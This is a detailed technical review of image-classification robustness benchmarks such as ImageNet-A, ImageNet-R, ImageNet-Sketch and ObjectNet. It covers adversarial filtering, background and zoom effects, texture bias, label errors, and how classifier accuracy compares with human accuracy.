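In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy initially dropped less on test sets made without adversarial filtering, but later models closed the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues compare this with Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference on which the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months after Swag was published, BERT scored 86%. In their view, adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the kinds of model that exist at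 the time.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest experiment on fairness, in which the same four language test sets were filtered with 18 different models in turn. All the models' scores fell. On one task where most models had scored 80% to 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. The models' ranking also depended on which one had done the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels people disputed, which makes sense because a good model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

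Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, gathered 10,980 pictures from existing test sets, including all four discussed here, that one version of OpenAI's CLIP got wrong at all 324 zoom settings. CLIP, which matches pictures to text descriptions, had far outscored AlexNet on each of those four sets, but on ImageNet-Hard it got 1.9% and AlexNet got 7.3%. AlexNet scored higher because the pictures were selected for CLIP's mistakes, not because it is the better classifier. ImageNet-A was likewise built from pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so it is a poor basis for comparing ResNet-50 with other models.

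Disputed labels are a smaller problem in ImageNet-A, thanks to the students. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers check the whole set and removed 127 pictures, or 1.7%. One "ambulance" photograph contained no ambulance, and another picture showed both a pug and a Rottweiler. So few errors can't explain a score of 2%, though they would matter for a classifier scoring near 100%.

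The dragonflies show how far a score on ImageNet-A can be from everyday accuracy. The filter kept 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs, so ResNet-50's accuracy on the full download was at most 89%. It may have been much lower, because the filter also deleted near misses and pictures that the network classified correctly in only one crop out of ten. On the dragonflies in ImageNet-A, which come from the same website, its accuracy is zero. The set isn't a representative sample of ResNet-50's errors either, because the cap makes common confusions rare and the hand selection favours clear pictures.

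### What goes wrong in the pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several recurring kinds of failure:

- **Colour and texture.** Some dragonfly pictures seem to go wrong this way. Another picture got the label "banana" with high confidence, and the correct label once the researchers changed its colours.
- **Background.** Classifiers tend to answer "hummingbird" for a hummingbird feeder, "shovel" for snow, "nail" for wood and "capuchin" for leafy branches with no monkey.
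- **Overgeneralised shapes.** Thin lines spreading from a point become a harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spider. Bicycles and even plain circles become tricycles, and keyboards become digital clocks.
- **Unstable answers.** For a swimming alligator, the label jumped between unrelated classes from one video frame to the next. Other pictures of the animal came out as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

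These are observations from browsing, with no count of how often each failure occurs. The team illustrated them with heatmaps. Basart (2021) explains in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that heatmaps trace a network's answer back to the parts of the image that raised or lowered its score. A heatmap can suggest that snow produced the answer "shovel", but confirming this requires changing the snow and seeing whether the answer changes.

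The training experiments provide a rough test of whether texture causes the failures on ImageNet-A. Training on pictures with painted textures was meant to make the network rely less on texture, but it added only 0.13 points. Either texture is a minor cause of the failures, or the training did not remove the kind of reliance on texture that causes them. The role of background has been tested more directly.

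### Removing the background

Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, in cluttered scenes or in odd places. Stingrays, for example, lie on the shore or leap through the air. Heatmaps for 100 random pictures showed that in about 70% of the misclassified ones, the region behind the wrong answer did not overlap the object. This is suggestive, but when a classifier labels a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench", the evidence for a bench naturally lies outside the lynx.

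For the main experiment, the volunteers drew a box around the labelled object in each of the remaining 7,373 pictures, and the networks received only the contents of the box.

| Network | Whole picture | Object's box only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp training | 44.7% | 59.6% |

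Borji's test with boxes on ObjectNet did not show how much of the gain came from enlarging the object. To find out, Li and colleagues grouped their boxes by size and gave each group to ResNet-50 at a reduced input size, which kept the objects about as large as in the full picture. Accuracy was 16.9%. They credit these first 17 points to removing the background and the remaining 8 to enlarging the object. Doubling the size of the small inputs raised accuracy to 27.0%, with the largest gains among small objects.

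ResNet-50 is an awkward choice for this split. It starts at zero only because the filter removed every picture it got right, so almost any change to the pictures would give it some new successes. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two ResNeXt networks, which the filter didn't use, gained 24 to 29 points from the boxes. Enlarging the whole picture, background included, gave ResNeXt-101 less than 2 points. Background therefore seems to matter a great deal here, though the estimate of its share as two thirds is less certain.

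Boxes drawn by people also give the classifier help it would not normally have. Li and colleagues therefore tried object detectors, which search a picture for likely objects and name each one. They trained the detectors on ImageNet pictures that came with boxes, and took the most confident answer as the label. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 scored 22.3%, nearly four times the plain network's score. The best combination, with EfficientNet-B7 and AdvProp, reached 54.0% with no help finding the objects in the test pictures.

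Background leaves many of the errors unexplained. Li and colleagues made another set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by cropping the pictures so that the object filled as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet. They kept 3,286 cropped pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong. Their best network scored 49.6% on these. Two volunteers, who had practised on 600 ImageNet pictures and scored at least 90% on a test, got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600 from the new set. Two others failed the test and did not continue. Here too, some of the gap between networks and people comes from keeping only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, but because the pictures were cropped, it is hard to blame the rest on small objects or cluttered scenes. Li and colleagues point to unusual angles, damage to the image and partly hidden objects.

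### Zooming in

Taesiri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without drawing any boxes. They resized each picture to 36 different scales and cut nine crops at each scale, giving the 324 zoom settings mentioned above. Just enlarging the ImageNet-A pictures and cropping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

ImageNet-A's filter rejected pictures that ResNet-50 recognised in any of ten standard crops. Each crop covers about seven eighths of the picture's shorter side, so the crops differ slightly in position and hardly at all in scale. A picture of a small animal in the middle of a large field could therefore pass the filter even if ResNet-50 could recognise the animal close up.

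Most of the useful crops are central. Taesiri and colleagues counted a picture as solved at a given position if a crop there, at any scale, produced the right answer. In ImageNet-A, central crops solved about 25 percentage points more pictures than crops at the worst of the eight other positions, and in ObjectNet the gap was about 23 points. In ImageNet itself, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it was about 5 points or less. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by learning to zoom in on the middle, without getting any better at recognising odd forms or poses.

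Zooming in can help a classifier even when it isn't given the correct answer. Researchers ran a transformer called ViT-B/32 on many zoomed-in crops of each picture and kept the answer with the highest confidence. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 9.6% to 24.7%, but lowered it by 1.4 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the object usually fills the frame already.

With all 324 of the study's settings, ResNet-50 gave the right answer on at least one crop for 66.7% of the ImageNet-A pictures. But 324 independent random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one about 80% of the time, so this figure does not show that better framing would let ResNet-50 recognise two thirds of the objects. With the 36 most useful settings, the figure was 55.7%, while guessing would reach at most 18%. That is a real effect of framing, although the researchers chose those settings by checking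 which ones gave correct answers. The failures are more informative, because ResNet-50 got a third of the pictures wrong at every scale and position in all 324 attempts.

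## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on drawings, toys and other renditions?

ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when tested only on ImageNet-R's 200 classes. On ImageNet-R's paintings, toys, tattoos and cartoons of the same classes, its error rate is 63.9%, which is 56 points higher. ImageNet-A contains photographs, like the images ResNet-50 was trained on, but renditions are nearly absent from ImageNet because its annotators were told to accept only photographs.

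A few classes, such as the extinct triceratops, contain many renditions anyway. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* counts 410 renditions among the 31,448 validation images that show a single class, or 1.3%. EfficientNetV2, a strong network trained on ImageNet, scored about 10 points lower on these than on single-class images in general. This drop is much smaller than 56 points, perhaps because the training images include similar toys and drawings of the same few classes.

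### Collecting the renditions

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "plush object". Crowd workers kept the images that showed the right class, such as the lighthouses among the results for "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures with more than one label. The team used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because some objects, such as radiators, rarely appear in art, and partly because workers would otherwise have had to tell similar terrier breeds apart in cartoons.

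Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch by typing "sketch of" and each class name into Google Images, with the colour filter set to black and white. They took 100 results per class and manually deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar classes. They aimed for 50 images in each of the 1,000 classes, and added flipped or rotated copies to classes that had fewer.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, so low scores on the two are not fully independent evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues added the ImageNet-Sketch drawings to ImageNet-R, leaving out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the "pirate ship" drawings, which did not match the class. Fifty drawings in each of the other 199 classes would come to almost 10,000, a third of ImageNet-R, but the real number is smaller because of the duplicates and black images left out.

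### What helped on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four kinds of remedy: larger networks, pretraining on more data, self-attention (extra modules that help a network relate distant parts of a picture) and data augmentation. The augmentation methods included AugMix and style transfer, both from the ImageNet-A tests. Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks.

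The team also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through a second network that normally returns a picture much like its input, such as an image-compression network. DeepAugment randomly alters this second network, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs, so that the output is distorted but still shows the object. The classifier then trains on both the distorted copies and the clean originals.

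| Network and training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, same 200 classes | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| with self-attention (CBAM) | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 |
| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| with speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 54.0 |
| with style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 |
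| with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 (largest version) | 93.8% | 42.5% | 51.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 93.9% | 52.1% | 41.8 |
| with Instagram pretraining | 95.9% | 75.8% | 20.1 |

The drop in the last column can be misleading, so accuracy on ImageNet-R is a better guide. Adversarial training has the smallest drop of any ResNet-50 in the table, but only because it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 17 points. It also lowered accuracy on renditions.

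By that measure, style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each added 5 to 6 points, and DeepAugment with AugMix added almost 11. A bigger network, ResNet-152, gained about 5 points without special training. Self-attention added only 0.7 points to ResNet-50, and another version of it took 0.3 to 1.6 points away from three larger networks.

DeepAugment worked even when the second network had random weights instead of trained ones, scoring 42.4% compared with 42.2% for the original version. The variety of the distortions may therefore be what matters.

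Pretraining gave the most uneven results. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, whose makers had also excluded renditions, added only 1 point on ImageNet-R, compared with 9 on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 33 points, but Instagram has many artistic renditions, and Hendrycks and colleagues said they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network.

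"The Many Faces of Robustness" claims in its abstract that DeepAugment outperforms models pretrained with 1,000 times more labelled data. This is true on the artificially corrupted images of ImageNet-C, where DeepAugment and AugMix together beat Instagram pretraining. On ImageNet-R, however, the Instagram-pretrained network is ahead by almost 24 points. Augmentation still improves accuracy on ImageNet-R, which matters in the dispute over whether such methods help on natural shifts.

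### Penalising guesses from small patches

Wang and colleagues designed a training method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation, to discourage a network from recognising objects by small local patterns, such as a bit of fur, and make it combine information from across the picture.

The first layer of a network describes each small patch of the picture (11 by 11 pixels in AlexNet) with a list of numbers. The method attaches a second, very simple classifier to this layer. This patch classifier receives the numbers for one patch at a time and tries to name the object in the whole picture. Training improves its guesses as far as possible. At the same time, training changes the first layer so that the guesses get worse, while the main network must still name the object correctly. In simplified notation, the main network minimises

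$$L = L_{\text{image}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} L_p,$$

where $L_{\text{image}}$ measures the error in the network's own answer, $L_p$ measures the patch classifier's error on patch $p$ of $P$ patches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, $L$ falls when the patch guesses get worse. If a patch of fur is enough to give away "Afghan hound", the first layer has to stop passing on that information in a form that one patch reveals by itself.

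Wang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and applied the method for five more passes through ImageNet's training photographs. Top-1 accuracy on the sketches rose from 12.04% to 13.06%, and top-5 accuracy from 24.80% to 26.27%. HEX, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, did about as well, with 12.92% top-1 and 26.54% top-5.

The new version scored one point higher than AlexNet, but the two differed on more sketches than that gain suggests. Both got 5,025 sketches right, AlexNet alone got another 1,098 right, and the new version alone got another 1,617 right. The new version's lead of 519 sketches is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images. But the comparison does not include an AlexNet trained for five extra passes without the penalty, so the extra training could account for part of the gain.

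ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,889 images, the number in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, rather than the 50,000 that the paper gives. The reported accuracies fit the larger total but not the smaller one.

Wang and colleagues looked at individual sketches that only the new version got right. The original AlexNet had called a stethoscope a hook, a tricycle a safety pin and an Afghan hound a mop. The researchers suspect that the original was responding to one part of each drawing, such as the curve of the stethoscope. The new version also got some sketches wrong that the original got right. It took three keyboards for crossword puzzles, two of them with missing keys. These are hand-picked cases, and nobody counted how many of the 1,617 fit the explanation.

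Wang, Ge and colleagues list higher scores for later methods on the dataset's page, *ImageNet Sketch* (2019, since updated). AlexNet reached 18.09% after training on pictures altered by random filters, and a ResNet-50 reached 30.9% after training on pictures altered to weaken texture cues. That is still about 45 points below the 76.1% that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets on ImageNet photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

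### Texture bias and the cat with elephant skin

Both teams had the same suspicion about what goes wrong. Texture bias is the tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than by overall shape, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of network to which AlexNet and ResNet-50 belong.)

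Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks and people on 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds. Both recognised nearly all of them, in colour or in grey. When the researchers filled the objects in with black or reduced them to edges, the networks did much worse than people. They noted that this might not show a bias towards texture. Edge pictures lack texture, but they are also unlike anything in the networks' training data, and that alone might cause the failures.

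So they used software to make pictures in which the two cues conflict, combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures in 16 everyday categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

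If an observer names the shape's category $S$ times and the texture's category $T$ times, the reported share of shape answers is $S/(S+T)$. This share excludes answers that match neither category, and both people and networks gave a substantial number of those.

| Observer | Answers with the shape's category | Answers with the texture's category |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
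| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Classifiers' reliance on texture seems to come largely from their training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures chose the shape's category over the texture's 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same network trained on the original pictures.

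They also tested networks that can use only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant ones. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. A network can therefore reach fairly high accuracy on ImageNet from local patterns alone, and training on its photographs does little to make a network learn more about shape than they require.

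### Does texture bias explain the failures on renditions?

If classifiers depend on natural texture, they should fail on renditions, and training that disrupts texture should help. Both happened on ImageNet-R, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as support for the idea that classifiers depend on texture. Style transfer is the most direct test because it replaces the textures in the training photographs. It raised accuracy by 5.4 points on renditions and lowered it by one point on ordinary photographs.

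The style-transfer network's gain was only a tenth of the 56 points that ResNet-50 lost, but texture may explain more of the loss, because that network was probably still quite biased towards texture. Its accuracy on the full ImageNet test was 74.6%, the same as a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures. The network that gave 81% shape answers was trained on repainted pictures alone and scored 60.2% on ImageNet. Its score on ImageNet-R would be better evidence of what happens when the bias largely goes away.

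Other results are harder to connect to texture. ResNet-152 gained about as much as the style-transfer network, with no change to the training pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that larger models have less texture bias, but they infer this from the same accuracy gains that texture bias is supposed to explain. Running the larger models on the cat-and-elephant pictures would have tested the idea separately. AugMix and DeepAugment disturb much more than texture, so their success doesn't identify the cause either.

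A network that prefers shape to texture isn't necessarily good at recognising shape. In the conflict experiment, AlexNet gave shape answers about twice as often as ResNet-50, but the experiment only measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, not how well it recognises a drawing that provides shape alone. On ImageNet-Sketch, the best AlexNet score on Wang and colleagues' page (18.09%) is below the lowest ResNet-50 score (24.49%). Both scores come from methods meant to improve performance on such pictures.

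A simpler explanation is that the networks had been trained on few renditions. Renditions differ from photographs in more than texture. A sketch also lacks colour and shading, and a cartoon may give an animal a huge head. The 33-point gain from Instagram pretraining is consistent with unfamiliarity being the main cause, though the same training may also have reduced texture bias. Both explanations can be true, because a network trained only on photographs rarely has to recognise shape without texture. These results don't show how much of the 56-point drop is due to each.

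Texture bias doesn't explain every failure under distribution shift. In the same study, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify shopfronts in North America. Its error rate rose from 27.2% on North American shopfronts to 56.7% on French ones, and none of the augmentations they tried helped much.

### Why the two scores cannot be compared

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R, and the texture-weakened one scores 30.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. These scores aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and ImageNet-R covers only 200. On photographs, restricting the test to those 200 classes lowers ResNet-50's error rate from 23.9% to 7.9%.

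Dogs are part of the reason. ImageNet-Sketch includes all 120 ImageNet breeds, many of them nearly identical in outline without colour. ImageNet-R includes only 31, although they make up a larger share of its classes (15.5%, compared with 12%). It still has a few hard pairs, such as toy and standard poodles, which differ mainly in size, and a drawing of a dog with nothing beside it doesn't show how big the dog is.

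Some ImageNet classes overlap. When Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard, they removed images labelled "sunglass", "sunglasses", "tub", "bathtub", "cradle", "bassinet", "projectile" and "missile", because the images often fit more than one of these labels. ImageNet-R includes "bathtub" and "missile" but not "tub" or "projectile". ImageNet-Sketch includes all eight, but they make up only 0.8% of its classes, so even guessing between the two labels in each pair would lower a classifier's accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

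The cleaning differed as well, and this shows in the labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates at least 2,861 wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch, or 5.6%, and at least 456 in ImageNet-R, or 1.5%. The estimate uses two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2. On relabelled ImageNet photographs, when the two models agreed on an answer, it was wrong 4.74% of the time. On ImageNet-Sketch, their shared answer contradicted the label 13.38% of the time. The study's researchers attribute the difference to wrong labels:

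$$(0.1338 - 0.0474) \times 33{,}120 \approx 2{,}861,$$

where 33,120 is the number of sketches on which the models agreed. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out every sketch on which the models disagreed. But it assumes that two agreeing models are as reliable on sketches as on photographs. If sketches lead both into the same mistakes more often, some of the 2,861 labels are correct after all.

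Guo (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, where one annotator found wrong labels on 34% of the sketches they could judge. Those sketches came from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that CLIP misclassified, and this kind of filtering is more likely to select images with wrong labels. Among ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong, for example, Guo found that 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. The 34% therefore can't be applied to ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, and Guo notes that nobody has independently relabelled ImageNet-Hard's sketches.

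If 5.6% is roughly right, correcting the labels would raise a classifier's score by at most about 6 points, so most of the loss on sketches would remain. Duplicates are less well documented. Hendrycks and colleagues found mirrored copies among the sketches they borrowed, which is consistent with how Wang and colleagues filled the smaller classes, but there seems to be no published count for the whole set. A mirrored copy adds little information about a classifier, and because of these copies ImageNet-Sketch has fewer distinct drawings than its total of 50,889 images.

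## How accurately do people recognise the same images?

The papers that introduced ObjectNet and ImageNet-A each gave one figure for human accuracy, about 95% and about 90% respectively, but neither figure came from a full experiment. Later researchers tested people more carefully on parts of both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. None of the studies discussed here measured people on ImageNet-R or on the whole of ImageNet-Sketch. Such measurements may exist elsewhere, but *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) noted that most test sets of this kind lacked human data and gave ImageNet-Sketch as an example.

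| Images | People | Answer format | Viewing time | Accuracy | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 7 annotators | Which objects are present; number of options not given | Not given | about 95% | Preliminary | Barbu and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | Graduate students who built the set; number not given | Not given; the students had memorised the classes | Not given | about 90% | Estimate | Hendrycks and colleagues |
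| ObjectNet, 600 images in 10 classes | 25 psychology students | One of 10 options | 200 ms | 92% | Measured | Kul |
| The same 600 images | The same 25 | One of 10 options | 50 ms | 86% | Measured | Kul |
| ObjectNet, 9 classes | 25 people from the same department | Any single word | 50 ms | 71% (83% with the object cut out) | Measured | Kul |
| ObjectNet, the same 9 classes | Another 25 | Any single word | Unlimited | 94% (96% with the object cut out) | Measured | Kul |
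| ObjectNet, 270 images in the same 9 classes | 398 people, online | One of 9 options | 50 ms | 86% | Measured | Kul |
| ImageNet-Sketch, 800 sketches | 7 people in a laboratory | One of 16 options | 200 ms | Higher than the models; no number stated | Measured | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R; all of ImageNet-Sketch | – | – | – | – | No measurement found | – |

### The makers' own figures

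Barbu and colleagues asked their seven annotators which objects were present in a scene. They don't report how many pictures each person saw, or whether anyone had the list of classes. Listing the objects in a scene is easier than the classifier's task. Someone who answers "desk, lamp, stapler" has presumably found the stapler, while a classifier whose first guess is "desk" is wrong under top-1 scoring. Top-5 accuracy is therefore the closer match, and the best networks reached 50% to 55% on it. People scored 95%, which is about 40 points higher, whereas the gap to ResNet-152's top-1 score of 29% is 66 points.

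The pictures that the annotators consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the class or an object from an angle that hid its shape, such as a pencil seen end-on.

Seven people is also a small sample. In the largest later study, the 398 participants' scores had a standard deviation of 13.5 points. If the seven annotators had varied that much, their average would have a standard error of $13.5/\sqrt{7} \approx 5$ points. They probably varied less, because the later study showed each picture for only a twentieth of a second.

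Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, in a single sentence, that their own graduate students would score 90%. These students were unusually well prepared, since they knew the class list by heart and had chosen the pictures themselves. Li and colleagues tested two volunteers on cropped ImageNet-A pictures, and both scored below 80%. Those pictures may be harder for people too, because ResNet-50 had misclassified them again after cropping, so the two scores don't refute the estimate. But the scores suggest that 90% is nearer the top of the human range than the middle.

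### Sketches and sixteen other kinds of altered picture

Geirhos and colleagues assembled 17 test sets and collected 85,120 answers from 90 observers, including the seven who saw sketches. Five of the sets each contain one kind of image: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, or the pictures with conflicting shape and texture from the 2018 study of texture bias. The researchers made the other twelve by altering photographs with software, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise.

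Each observer sat in a darkened room about a metre from a screen. A picture a little under six centimetres wide appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, called a mask, to limit further processing of the picture. The observer then clicked one of 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "chair" or "airplane". Before the experiment, observers named all 16 categories aloud and practised on 320 undistorted pictures, with a beep after each mistake. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

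To get the same 16 answers out of a network with 1,000 classes, the researchers averaged its probabilities within each category:

$$p(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{dog class } i),$$

where $n$ is the number of ImageNet's dog classes in the category. The category with the highest average is the network's answer. A network that takes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is still right, since both are dogs. Dividing by $n$ stops dogs from winning simply because ImageNet has so many classes of them. The 16 categories cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and no network needed retraining.

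The best of the 52 models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.9% over all the sets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images averaged 73.3%, and Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, averaged 82.9%. Geirhos and colleagues report that the last two beat the human average, so that average must have been below 73.3%. Such a low score for people choosing among 16 familiar categories shows how badly the software had damaged some of the pictures, although the researchers left out the most extreme versions, on which people scored less than 20%.

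People were still more accurate than the classifiers on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict pictures and blurred photographs. The study's tables give accuracy only as an average over all 17 sets, so they don't show how large the lead on sketches was. People had only a fifth of a second to view each image and might well have done better with longer, which makes their lead more impressive.

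Missing or misleading texture doesn't seem to fully explain the human lead. Sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings lack texture, blur removes fine texture, and the conflict pictures have misleading texture. But the repainted photographs also have misleading texture, and the best models beat people on them. The conflict pictures are doubtful evidence, because their answers are "correct" only if we decide that shape counts and texture doesn't.

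The result is also weak evidence of human accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch as a whole. The observers saw only 800 sketches, or 1.6% of the set, and sorted them into broad categories such as dog and chair. Most people would do far worse on the complete benchmark, where they would have to identify a dog as one of 120 breeds from a black-and-white drawing.

### The undergraduates who did no better than networks

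*A Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, a short abstract, reports that 25 undergraduates and a group of convolutional networks had similar overall accuracy, which seems to contradict the view that people are far more accurate than networks on ObjectNet. The abstract mentions "the ten categories of objects" that were "easiest, moderate and hardest" for the networks, which could mean ten classes in total or thirty, with ten at each level of difficulty.

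The first experiment in a 2026 journal article with the same title as Kul's thesis appears to be the full account. It also had 25 participants, from the University of Plymouth's School of Psychology, and it used ten classes: three that were hard for networks (plate, vase and basket), four that were moderate (TV, doormat, helmet and mug) and three that were easy (drill, plunger and safety pin). Each person saw 60 pictures of each class twice, once for 200 milliseconds and once for 50, and pressed a number key to choose among the ten names.

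The students' 92% at 200 milliseconds is close to the 95% that Barbu and colleagues reported, but the networks' task was different. ResNet-152 chose among 1,000 labels when it scored 29% on ObjectNet. The networks in Kul's experiment chose among 11, including two for helmets, which ImageNet divides into crash helmets and football helmets. Kul also retrained the last layer of each network on ImageNet photographs of those classes. Before testing anyone, Kul discarded pictures in which the object was blurred, partly hidden, partly out of frame or displaced from the centre by something else. All three changes make the task easier for a network, and Kul doesn't separate their effects.

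The article is not entirely clear about how well the convolutional networks did. According to its results, people beat all of them, by a wide margin at 200 milliseconds and a smaller one at 50. But according to its discussion, all the networks except VGG-19 were comparable to people at 50 milliseconds, which is closer to the abstract's claim. The newer models did better. CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, matched the students' 92%.

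The average also depends on which ten classes were chosen. The networks all did at least as well as people on drills, plungers and safety pins. People were far ahead on plates, vases and baskets, except that CoCa beat them on baskets. Kul chose the mix of classes based on how hard they were for networks. With seven hard classes and three easy ones, the same people would have clearly outscored the same networks.

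### The same options

Kul's other two experiments show how much the answer format matters. Both used the same nine classes and showed people each picture for 50 milliseconds. In one, people typed any single word to name the object that stood out, and the models chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. In the other, people and models both chose among the nine class names.

| Answer format, whole pictures | People | CoCa |
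|---|---|---|
| Free naming for people, 1,000 labels for CoCa | 71% | 70% |
| Nine options for both | 86% | 92% |

CoCa classifies by matching a picture to class names in text, so it needed no retraining between the two tests. Shortening its list of names alone raised its accuracy by 22 points. People gained 15 points, but this comparison is looser because the first group was 25 people in a laboratory and the second was 398 people on their own computers. People and CoCa were level with free naming, but CoCa was ahead with nine options, so the choice of format determines whether machines appear to have overtaken people on ObjectNet.

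Lucky guesses explain very little of this. If a person recognises a share $r$ of the pictures and guesses at random among $k$ options on the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$a = r + \frac{1-r}{k}.$$

For $a = 86\%$ and $k = 9$, $r$ is 84%, so guessing adds less than two points. The list helps mainly because people can see from it what they are looking for. In free naming, people often called helmets balls, bowls, mugs or plates. A list of nine names without "ball" or "bowl" rules out two of those mistakes. People can also see from the list that they should name the mug and ignore the table it is standing on.

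Neither format is obviously right. Choosing from nine options is very different from choosing from 1,000 labels, as a deployed classifier does, and free naming lets people use words the classifier doesn't have. Kul suggests giving people the 1,000 labels as well.

### Practice

A person who doesn't know that "bath towel" and "dishrag" are separate classes will lose points even if they see the image clearly. This hardly matters with 10 or 16 everyday class names, but it does with 200 or 1,000. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people on 3,000 pictures before testing them on all 1,000 classes. Their accuracy on ImageNetV2 stayed within one percentage point of their accuracy on the original ImageNet.

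Retraining can give networks practice too. Kul's first experiment retrained the networks' last layers on about 13,000 labelled photographs of the tested classes. The students got no feedback, though they had seen everyday objects such as mugs all their lives. Kul warns that such fine-tuning may overestimate machines' performance relative to people's. Geirhos and colleagues instead averaged the networks' existing outputs, partly because retraining would have involved many choices that could bias the result.

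### The same crop

People and networks should also get the same part of the picture. In an earlier experiment by the group behind the 17 test sets, people often saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 31% more area than the 224 by 224 pixels that standard ImageNet networks take in. Geirhos and colleagues cropped those pictures to the smaller size before showing them to new observers.

Cropping closely around the object changes the image more, and it helps people too. In Kul's naming experiment, people's accuracy at 50 milliseconds rose from 71% on whole pictures to 83% on cut-out objects, while CoCa's rose from 70% to 75%. With unlimited time, people improved only from 94% to 96%. Kul's conclusion that machines gain more from isolating the object therefore holds for CoCa only when the people have unlimited time. The settings may be part of the difficulty, since by Kul's count 44% of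 the whole pictures showed the object somewhere unusual, such as a plate on a bed.

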